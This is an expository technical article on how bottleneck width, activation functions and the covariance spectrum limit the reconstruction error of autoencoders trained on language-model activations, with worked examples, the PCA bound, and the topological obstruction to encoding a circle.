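# Bottleneck width and reconstruction limits in autoencoders of neural network activations

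## Autoencoders of activations and how their error is measured

An autoencoder is a model that learns to copy its input through an intermediate code. In an autoencoder of activations, the inputs are the internal vectors of another neural network, usually a language model. Each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers that is hard to read directly, and researchers hope that a well-chosen code will break it into parts that a person can name. The copy is almost never exact. Its error depends on how much information the code can carry, and the most visible limit on that is the code's width, the number of units it has.

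The networks are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who publicly released the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, point out that earlier layers affect later ones only through this vector, and that a single layer's contribution is typically a small fraction of it. An *activation* is the vector of *d* numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token. The input dimension *d* is 768 in the small GPT-2, 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

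### Encoder, code and decoder

The encoder turns the activation *x* into a code *z*, and the decoder turns *z* into a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts both so that *x̂* is close to *x* on average. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, notes that an encoder and decoder with enough freedom can learn the identity function, which is useless because it only copies the input. To prevent this, researchers usually make the code narrower than the input or push most of its entries towards zero. Michelucci tests narrower codes on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Codes of 64 units give good reconstructions, and codes of 16 units give mostly legible ones. With 8 units, the autoencoder reconstructs a 4 as a 9.

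For example, let *d* = 3 and *x* = (4, 3, 1), and let the code have one unit. The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. The decoder multiplies the same direction by 5 and outputs (4, 3, 0). It recovers the first two coordinates exactly from a single number, and the squared error of 1 comes entirely from the third.

Each unit of the code is called a *latent*. The example uses a *linear decoder*, which sums fixed directions, each weighted by a latent, and adds a constant vector (zero here). The width *n* is the number of latents. A code is *undercomplete* if *n* is smaller than *d* and *overcomplete* if *n* is larger. This notation follows *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), but it varies between papers. Gemma Scope, for example, uses *n* for the input dimension and *M* for the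 width.

### Why anyone would use a code wider than the input

Researchers use overcomplete codes because of a guess about how networks store information, even though such a code has enough room to list all *d* coordinates directly.

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network represents properties of its input, called *features*, as directions in the space of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence for this, including the "vector arithmetic" that works on word embeddings. The *superposition* hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. These directions interfere, but the network can mostly distinguish the features if only a few are present at a time. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. The paper describes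 one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the natural code for an activation has more than *d* directions, with few in use at once. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

They left open whether networks are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesised cause of such mixed neurons. The words "latent" and "feature" therefore need separate meanings. A latent is whatever the autoencoder learned, and a feature is what the network supposedly represents. Early papers used "feature" for both, and Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" to avoid the confusion.

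### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has a linear decoder, usually an overcomplete code, and some mechanism that keeps most latents at zero. Its equations are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has *n* rows and *d* columns, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has *d* rows and *n* columns. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder's directions, and together they form the *dictionary*. The sparsity *k*, also written L0, is the number of latents that are nonzero for one activation, or its average over many. The variants differ in the function σ and in what training penalises:

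- **ReLU** replaces negative values by zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term (the L1 penalty) is the sum of the latents' sizes times a constant.
- **TopK** keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error alone, and the designer chooses *k* directly.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ, one per latent, and otherwise outputs zero. The penalty is λ times the number of nonzero latents, so *k* varies from token to token.

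Suppose the dictionary for the three-number example has four directions: the three coordinate axes and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their dot products with *x* = (4, 3, 1) are 4, 3, 1 and 5. A plain ReLU keeps all four, so the decoder counts the first two coordinates twice and produces (8, 6, 1), with a squared error of 25. An encoder bias of −4 silences the first three latents, but it also cuts the fourth from 5 to 1, and the error is still 17. TopK with *k* = 1, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5, keeps the 5 intact and reduces the error to 1. (These weights are untrained, and training would reduce the ReLU's error.) *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture of the same problem to motivate JumpReLU. In a ReLU, one setting controls both *whether* a latent is active and *how strongly*, while a threshold separates the two. The L1 penalty makes the problem worse because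 it penalizes the size of a latent as well as whether it is active.

Two dictionaries of equal width can differ in reconstruction error because they use different activation functions. With a dictionary of 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues got lower error from TopK than from ReLU at the same sparsity. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK, and often slightly more accurately.

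### From squared error to explained variance

The basic measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ over activations. On its own it says little, because the typical length of an activation varies by orders of magnitude between layers. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial competitor that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

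*Explained variance* is one minus this. A perfect copy scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and an autoencoder that does worse than the constant guess scores below 0.

Some papers divide by the average squared length $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ instead. This equals the variance around the mean plus the squared length of the mean, so it is never smaller than the variance, and the resulting score is never lower. Suppose the variance around the mean is 4, the mean has squared length 36, and the autoencoder's mean squared error is 1. The centred score is 1 − 1/4, or 75% explained, while the uncentred score is 1 − 1/40, or 97.5%. A baseline that always outputs the mean would score 0% on the centred scale and 90% on the uncentred one.

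*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses a subtler variation, with the variance of the error in the numerator. Read literally, that formula leaves out any error that is the same for every activation. A trained constant vector in the decoder should remove most such error anyway, so the difference should be small.

### Massive activations

A few tokens can dominate the score because transformers often produce *massive activations*. At a few positions, often the first in a text, a few coordinates take very large values, and the whole vector can be ten to a hundred times longer than its neighbours.

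Suppose 999 of 1,000 activations lie at squared distance 1 from the mean and one outlier lies at squared distance 10,000. An autoencoder that reconstructs the outlier perfectly and outputs the mean for everything else explains 91% of the variance, compared with 9% for one that reconstructs the other 999 perfectly and outputs the mean for the outlier.

Real models are not far from this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (the direction in which the data vary most). Call that share *w*. Unexplained variance is then a weighted average of the error along that direction and the error everywhere else:

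$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is nearly zero and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is about $U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $1/(1-w)$ is roughly 890. The dictionary for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

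Extreme activations can also make the measured error too high. Qwen Scope is a public set of dictionaries trained without extreme activations. On all tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan measured an unexplained variance of 1.02 for one of these dictionaries, slightly worse than guessing the mean. When they dropped the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, the figure fell to 0.24. At layer 30 a similar filter raised it from 0.07 to 0.28, so the correction to a raw score can go in either direction.

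The length of the test passages also affects the measured error, because short passages contain proportionally more first tokens. A released dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M left 2.4% of the variance unexplained on 128-token passages and 11.9% on 2,049-token ones, though its error outside the dominant direction changed little (19.4% and 17.8%). Leaving out the first token solves the problem for only some models. It cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

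Massive activations draw attention towards particular tokens, and the network's later computation relies on this, so filtering them out for good discards something the network uses. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder without these activations. It was as good as the standard one on ordinary tokens (9.3% unexplained against 9.4%), but on all tokens its unexplained variance was 3.5, against 0.004, and GPT-2 predicted text much worse when running on its reconstructions. A filtered or normalised score is the better guide to how well a dictionary copies ordinary tokens, which is mostly what people want to know, but it doesn't show how well the dictionary copies the other tokens.

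### Which study uses which score

Gao and colleagues deal with the problem before training by subtracting from each activation the average of its own coordinates and scaling the result to length one, so that a token with a very large activation counts no more than any other. For one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total error in the original space, but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also scale activations to length one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where the autoencoder's code is a passage of English text. Lieberum and colleagues multiply every activation by the same constant in training, but this constant cancels out of the ratio. They also exclude special tokens, such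 as the start-of-text marker, from the score.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, report an "explained variance" with the raw squared length in the denominator, and state that it is uncentred. They found that without a filter, fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, divide each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, then average the ratios. This removes the extra weight of tokens with very long activations, but tokens with unusually short ones can produce huge ratios, so they discard the top and bottom 5% before averaging. As a check, they also measured the angle between each activation and its reconstruction, which does not depend on length, and found the same pattern across layers.

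| Study | Preparation of the activations | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | centring over each activation's own coordinates, then unit length | error of predicting the mean |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | unit length | error of predicting the mean |
| Lieberum and colleagues | removal of special tokens | error of predicting the mean |
| Delisle and Tan | none for the main score; a second score omits the first principal component | error of predicting the mean |
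| Cagnetta and Acevedo | removal of tokens above 20 times the median squared length | raw squared length |
| Zaher and colleagues | none; trimmed mean over the middle 90% of per-token ratios | each token's own squared length |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even for the same dictionary. For example, Zaher and colleagues evaluate dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released, but the two studies' scores measure different things. It is much safer to compare a narrow and a wide dictionary on the same tokens within one study.

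### Width is one limit among several

The number of latents, the number active at once, and the kind of decoder all restrict a code. A linear decoder can only add up fixed directions, while a nonlinear one can trace curves. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible point, but would reveal nothing about structure. They also caution against assuming that lower error is necessarily better when comparing codes of different widths, because a wider code is a looser bottleneck.

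Numerical precision also limits how much information a latent can hold. A single real number could in principle hold an arbitrary amount, but a latent is stored in 16 or 32 bits, and training cannot use all of them. When the encoder and decoder are linear and every latent is free to be active, width is the only restriction that matters, and the smallest achievable error has an exact formula.

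## Linear bottlenecks and the PCA limit

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best reconstruction from a bottleneck of width *n* keeps only the *n* perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those directions, so no linear autoencoder of width *n* can have a lower error than PCA with *n* components. This limit depends only on how the variance of the activations spreads over directions, which researchers can measure without training an autoencoder.

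### The exact limit

Let $C=\mathbb{E}[(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^\top]$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are the *principal directions*, all perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along $v_i$. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the *spectrum*, and their sum is the total variance. The smallest mean squared error at width *n* is the sum of the eigenvalues after the *n*-th, so

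$$\text{least unexplained variance}(n)=\frac{\lambda_{n+1}+\dots+\lambda_d}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

If *d* = 3 and the variances are 6, 3 and 1, one latent leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and two latents leave 10%.

The result rests on a theorem of Eckart and Young (1936) about approximating a matrix by one of lower rank. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) recount in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that Bourlard and Kamp (1988) characterised the best linear autoencoders, and that Baldi and Hornik (1989) extended the analysis to every point where the gradient of the error is zero.

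The derivation starts with two simplifications, which Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, sets out. The best constant vector in the decoder cancels the effect of the mean, whatever the encoder's constants are, so the task reduces to copying centred activations with the two matrices alone. Then, for a fixed decoder, every output lies in the *n*-dimensional subspace that the decoder's columns span. The closest point in it to an activation is the perpendicular projection, and a linear encoder can compute this exactly:

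$$W_{\text{enc}}=(W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}})^{-1}W_{\text{dec}}^\top .$$

It remains to choose the subspace. Projection loses all the variance outside the subspace and none of the variance inside it, so the best subspace is the one with the most variance inside. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The variance inside is

$$\sum_{j=1}^n u_j^\top C\,u_j=\sum_{i=1}^d w_i\lambda_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=1}^n (u_j\cdot v_i)^2 .$$

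Each weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to *n*. The weighted sum of the eigenvalues is therefore largest when the *n* largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, which is the PCA solution.

(The formula assumes that each latent is an exact real number. With a limited number of bits, the same eigenvalues still determine the best error for Gaussian data, through a rule known as water-filling.)

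### Why a cleverer encoder does not help

Autoencoders of activations usually have a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder. PCA is still the reconstruction limit for these autoencoders when *n* is smaller than *d*.

The decoder's output is $\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Whatever the code *z* is, this point lies in a flat subspace *F* with at most *n* dimensions, shifted away from the origin by $b_{\text{dec}}$. For one latent *F* is a line, and for two it is a plane. The error on an activation is therefore at least its squared distance to *F*:

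$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{dist}(x,F)^2\;\ge\;\lambda_{n+1}+\dots+\lambda_d .$$

The second inequality holds because the best flat subspace passes through the mean and contains the top *n* principal directions. The bound doesn't depend on the encoder, so it is the same for a ReLU, a TopK rule, a deep network and an exhaustive search over all possible codes. Requiring sparsity can raise the lowest achievable error but can't reduce it, since it rules out some codes that PCA can use.

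The bound concerns the width *n* and not the number of active latents *k*, and it drops to zero once *n* reaches *d*. A wide sparse code can thus beat a PCA code that uses the same number of coefficients per token. Delisle and Tan tested this with 64 coefficients, scoring only the variance outside the first principal component. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the next 64 principal components left 52% of that variance unexplained. When they instead picked the 64 largest coefficients for each token from among all the components, the figure fell to 43%. A sparse autoencoder with 9,216 latents left 21%. The last two codes draw on 2,304 and 9,216 directions respectively, so the bound for a width of 64 does not apply to them. (They also have to record which 64 directions they used, which costs information.)

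The bound uses the covariance of the activations on which the autoencoder is scored, and PCA fitted to a small sample can do worse. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) studies data that varies equally in every direction except one, where it varies more. If the extra variance is below a threshold, the sample's principal components carry essentially no information about that direction. Most of the activation studies below have far more samples than dimensions, so this is a concern for the weakest components rather than the strongest.

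### Training finds the subspace but not the directions

Suppose two latents carry the numbers *a* and *b*. An encoder that outputs *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead, with a decoder that undoes the mixing, produces exactly the same reconstruction. More generally, for any invertible *n* × *n* matrix *G*,

$$(W_{\text{dec}}G^{-1})(G\,W_{\text{enc}})=W_{\text{dec}}W_{\text{enc}} .$$

All these versions have the same squared error, so minimising it determines the subspace but not the individual latents. Plaut points out that the latents are generally correlated and not ordered by variance. Codes of different widths are also not nested, so dropping half the latents of a 16-unit code does not give the best 8-unit code.

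This is a serious defect for interpretability, since a single latent of a linear autoencoder means nothing by itself. Sparsity removes much of the freedom to mix latents, because most mixtures of sparse latents are not sparse.

Training is comparatively unlikely to get stuck at the wrong subspace. Kunin and colleagues show that, if the eigenvalues are all different, the gradient vanishes at the subspace spanned by any *n* principal directions, but only the top *n* give a minimum. For any other set, rotating one of the chosen directions towards an omitted direction with more variance lowers the error.

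**L2 regularisation** narrows the choice of latents. It adds γ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, which penalises lopsided pairs of encoder and decoder. Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder must then be the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient of the loss is zero. The latents can still be mixed by rotations and reflections, but only by those, and a singular value decomposition of the decoder (a standard matrix factorisation) recovers the principal directions.

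The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. With the squared error averaged over activations, the best regularised autoencoder multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $1-\gamma/\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ is larger than $\gamma$, and discards it otherwise. If $\gamma = 1$, a component with variance 4 is scaled to three quarters of its original size, which leaves a squared error of one sixteenth of its variance. A component with variance 0.5 is discarded even if the code has room for it, and adding more data does not change this.

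Plaut had proposed the same recovery method for ordinary linear autoencoders and found that it worked on images of digits, but the proof was wrong. Kunin and colleagues found that Plaut's code used L2 regularisation, which explained why the method had worked. Plaut withdrew the theorem and kept the claim as a hypothesis.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, give each latent a different penalty. Every local minimum is a global one, and at a global minimum the latents are the principal directions in order of variance. The least penalized latent matches the direction with the most variance.

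The catch is the "eventually" in the title. Training quickly finds the right subspace, and then the latents rotate into place along a narrow, almost flat valley. Bao and colleagues measure the difficulty by the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature at the solution, and derive a lower bound for it. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/*i*, their formula gives at least 167 at a width of 10 and about 63,000 at a width of 100. The reconstruction error barely changes during this phase, so a flat error curve is poor evidence that the latents have settled. (They also propose a modified update rule that rotates the latents much faster.)

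### A linear autoencoder that gets stuck

The guarantee that training can escape from bad solutions depends on the encoder and decoder having separate weights. In a *weight-tied* autoencoder, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so training adjusts only one matrix. The autoencoder can still represent the PCA solution, but *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) proves that training can end at a different solution.

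They analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a code much narrower than the input and random initial weights. The outcome depends on two quantities. One is κ, the squared length of a typical row of the encoder at the start. The other is $w_0$, the fraction of directions in which the training data do not vary at all. Training gets trapped if

$$\kappa>2\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa-1}\,w_0^2>4 .$$

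The 2 comes from overshoot. A tied latent whose row has squared length *a* multiplies the input's component along that row by *a*, when the correct factor is 1. If *a* is greater than 2, the overshoot is larger than the component itself, so the reconstruction would be better without the latent. Gradient descent can reduce this error by shortening the row or by turning it towards directions in which the data vary less. If there are enough directions with no variance, the row may turn into one of them before it has shortened. The latent is then always zero on the training data, the gradient vanishes, and training stops at a local minimum where the latent explains none of the variance.

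For κ = 10, the condition is $w_0$ > 0.6. With random Gaussian data, this means the number of training vectors must be less than 40% of the input dimension.

Hardly anyone trains an autoencoder of activations on so little data. Delisle and Tan, for example, used five million activations with at most 8,192 dimensions. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder but then updated the two separately. If $w_0$ is zero, the trap cannot occur at any κ. The theorem also describes the limit of very large dimensions over a fixed training time, though Golikov and colleagues found that it agreed well with experiments on small image sets. For activations, the result is therefore less a practical problem than a reason to check the assumptions behind the classical guarantee.

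### An example with 2,304 dimensions

How much a narrow linear code loses depends on the shape of the spectrum. Take *d* = 2,304, as in Gemma 2 2B, and suppose that the *i*-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/*i*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* is close to ln *m* + 0.577, so the unexplained share at width *n* is about

$$\frac{\ln(2304/n)}{\ln 2304+0.577}.$$

For *n* = 230 this is 2.30/8.32, or 28%. The last column below shows what happens if all the eigenvalues are equal instead.

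| Width *n* | Share of *d* | Unexplained, eigenvalues ∝ 1/*i* | Unexplained, equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| 1,152 | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 2,120 | 92% | 1% | 8% |

With the 1/*i* spectrum, the first tenth of the width captures 72% of the variance, but getting from 92% to 99% takes almost another thousand latents because the remaining variance is spread across many small components.

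There is some reason to expect power laws like this one. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) shows, under certain assumptions, that the covariance spectrum of token embeddings inherits the power law of token frequencies, in which a few tokens are very common and many are rare. Token embeddings are the input to the network's first layer, so this argument is only suggestive for the activations of later layers.

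The number of components needed to capture most of the variance depends strongly on the exponent. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits spectra of the form $i^{-\alpha}$ to activations inside the feed-forward layers of language models and describes a sharp transition near α = 1.2. According to the paper, capturing 80% of the variance takes at least half the components below this value and fewer than a tenth above it. Summing the series for *d* = 2,304 gives a more gradual change, with 80% of the variance requiring 64% of the components at α = 0.5, 19% at α = 1 and 5% at α = 1.2.

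### Measured spectra of the residual stream

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the principal components that reach 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in 16 models. These are the counts for 90% in six of them:

| Model | *d* | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
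| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |

Excluding the very small counts, capturing 90% of the variance takes between a quarter and slightly more than half of the dimensions. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that early layers spread their variance over more components than later layers. Gemma fits this pattern, but Llama and OLMo spread their variance most widely in the middle layers, so depth alone does not reliably predict how widely variance is spread.

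The 1/*i* example roughly approximates Gemma-2-2B. It predicts that 36, 190 and 1,003 components explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance. The measured counts are 216, 505 and 1,129 in the first layer and 8, 130 and 794 in the middle layer, so variance is more spread out than predicted in the first layer and more concentrated in the leading components in the middle one. Much of this concentration comes from one outlying direction. With the first component excluded, the example predicts that the next 64 leave 49% of the remaining variance unexplained, close to the 52% that Delisle and Tan measured.

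Massive activations cause the counts of 1. The effect often fades by the last layer. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found 93 to 94% of the variance along the first component at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% in the final block. This matches the jump back to 1,925 components in the larger Pythia model.

There is no such count for Llama-3.1-8B, but its first component dominates when the start-of-text marker is included. *Model Internal Sleuthing* analyzes only words and leaves out the marker, which probably explains why it finds that Llama's middle layer needs 240 components to reach 50% of the variance.

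In GPT-2, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) finds that 2 of the 768 principal components explain 90% of the variance after block 3, and that 64 explain about 99%. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2's middle layer are compatible with this. In their results, the first component plus 64 more leave 54% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, but the variance outside that component is only about 3% of the total.

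Rescaling every activation to length one does not make studies comparable. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) rescales activations this way in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that 30 components explain 40 to 90% of the variance, with *d* around 5,000. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Llama's middle layer needs 727 components to reach 70%. *Functional Subspace* pools all the layers and uses only prompts that contain worked examples of a task. Differences between layers and the narrow range of text probably explain much of the gap.

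### Effective rank, and the outputs of attention and MLPs

The *effective rank* condenses a spectrum into a single number of dimensions. It treats the spectrum as a probability distribution and takes the exponential of its entropy:

$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If *m* of the values $s_i$ are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is *m*. Papers define $s_i$ differently. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, while *Spectral Lens* (2026) uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.

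Taking the square root makes the spectrum much flatter. For the 1/*i* example with 2,304 dimensions, the effective rank is about 1,780 (77% of *d*) when computed from singular values and about 300 (13% of *d*) when computed from eigenvalues. Both values are for the same activations, whose top 230 components hold 72% of the variance.

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward part), which processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues collected ten million activations each from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, leaving out those with extreme lengths. They found an effective rank of about 60% of *d* for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. The pattern held across layers, datasets and four model families. Because these figures come from singular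 values, 90% does not mean that the variance is spread almost evenly, but the three kinds of activation can still be compared fairly because the calculation is the same for each.

Other measurements in the same paper support this. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the singular values of the attention output are below 1% of the largest, so the variance along those directions is less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum. None of the singular values of the MLP output or the residual stream are that small.

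They also deleted an activation entirely, restored its components from largest to smallest, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Repairing 99% took 39% of the components for attention outputs, 95% for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream. So a linear code of 1,600 latents would be enough for that layer's attention output, while the residual stream would need nearly 4,000 of its 4,096 dimensions.

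Attention outputs have lower rank than other activations, partly because of how attention heads share the space. Each head writes into its own small subspace. Together these subspaces have just enough dimensions to fill the whole space, so any overlap leaves part of it unused. Wang and colleagues found that much of the low rank arises because the matrix that combines the heads then shrinks some directions further.

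### What the spectrum leaves out

About half of the principal components of Llama's middle-layer activations explain 90% of the variance, but Wang and colleagues needed nearly all of them to restore the model's predictions. The variance along a direction is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the network uses it.

*Variance Is Not Importance* tests this by replacing GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 with their PCA reconstructions and measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. With 64 components, which capture 99% of the variance, the perplexity is 524. With 256 components, which capture 99.9%, it is still 145. For comparison, the loss that Delisle and Tan report for unmodified GPT-2 on Wikipedia text corresponds to a perplexity of about 52. Perplexity is high despite these variance percentages partly because the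 outlying direction inflates them.

A second test, on the model Mistral, compared the top 128 principal directions with the 128 directions that correlate best with activations 16 blocks later. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two unrelated sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so variance was almost no help in finding the predictive directions.

The best width for a later task can also differ from the best width for reconstruction. Njaradi and colleagues analyse a method that fits PCA to unlabelled data, then makes a linear prediction from the retained components. Adding components always improves reconstruction of the data used to fit the PCA, but the most compressed representations predicted best when there was plenty of unlabelled data and few labelled examples.

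A more basic limitation is that the covariance matrix contains only second moments: the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Very different data can share them. Consider three distributions in the plane:

- the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely
- a round Gaussian cloud with variance ½ in each coordinate
- a circle of radius 1, with points spread evenly around it

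The four points, the cloud and the circle all have the same covariance matrix, with two eigenvalues of ½, so PCA with one component leaves half the variance unexplained in each case. A sparse autoencoder with four latents, only one of them active at a time, can reconstruct the four points perfectly, but not the cloud. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle fixes each point. A nonlinear decoder that maps this angle to its point on the circle can therefore reconstruct the data from one latent, but a linear decoder cannot, because its outputs all lie on a straight line.

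## Nonlinear bottlenecks and curved data

If activations lie near a curved surface, a bottleneck with a nonlinear decoder may reconstruct them from far fewer numbers than PCA needs. The unit circle is the simplest case, and it shows both the gain and the main obstacle.

### Average and worst-case error on a circle

The total variance of points spread evenly around the unit circle is 1, and PCA with one component leaves half of it unexplained. A nonlinear autoencoder could instead encode each point as its angle φ, from −π to π, and decode it as (cos φ, sin φ). This would reconstruct every point exactly, but the angle jumps from π to −π at one point of the circle, and a neural network encoder cannot reproduce the jump because it computes a continuous function. It can follow the angle around most of the circle, but on the remaining arc its output has to go back through all the values in between.

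Suppose this arc takes up 1% of the circle and the autoencoder reconstructs the other 99% exactly. On the arc, the input hardly moves while the output sweeps around almost the whole circle. The squared distance between a fixed point on the circle and a random one averages 2, so the unexplained variance is about 2%. With an arc of 0.1% it is about 0.2%, and shrinking the arc further can make the average error arbitrarily small.

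The largest error at any single point is at least 1. The difference between the codes at θ and at the opposite point, θ + π, changes sign when θ moves half a turn, because the two points swap. This difference is continuous, so it must be zero at some angle, where the two opposite points share a code. (This is the simplest case of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem.) The decoder gives both points the same output, and they are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them.

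| One-number code for the circle | Unexplained variance | Largest distance between a point and its copy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess at the centre | 100% | 1 |
| PCA | 50% | 1 |
| Angle, with a return arc of 1% | about 2% | 2 |

The angle code has by far the lowest average error but the largest worst-case error, since at its worst point it outputs the opposite side of the circle. No continuous one-number code has a lower worst-case error than the constant guess. Autoencoder training minimises the average error, so an autoencoder can leave very little variance unexplained and still reconstruct a few inputs completely wrong.

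In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck on 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle. It learned the angle almost everywhere but failed near one point, where the loss was about a thousand times that of a typical point. The region of failure shrank very slowly with further training, perhaps logarithmically, and persisted with wider hidden layers, an extra layer and other activation functions. When the training data were sparse in one part of the circle, the failure moved there, because errors there add least to the average loss.

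Batson and colleagues were interested in particle physics, where researchers use high reconstruction error to flag unusual collisions. On the evenly sampled circle, however, the point with the highest error was no more unusual than any other. Similarly, a token's activation may have a large error only because it lies where the autoencoder had to tear the data.

### When an exact copy is possible

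A continuous encoder and decoder can reconstruct a data set exactly only if the data set has an *embedding* in the code space, meaning a continuous one-to-one map into that space whose inverse is also continuous. A circle has an embedding in the plane but not in a line. Batson and colleagues made this observation, and Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, state it as an equivalence. If decoding undoes encoding on the data, the decoder is a continuous inverse of the encoder there, so the encoder embeds the data. Conversely, one can extend any embedding and its inverse to an encoder and a decoder defined everywhere.

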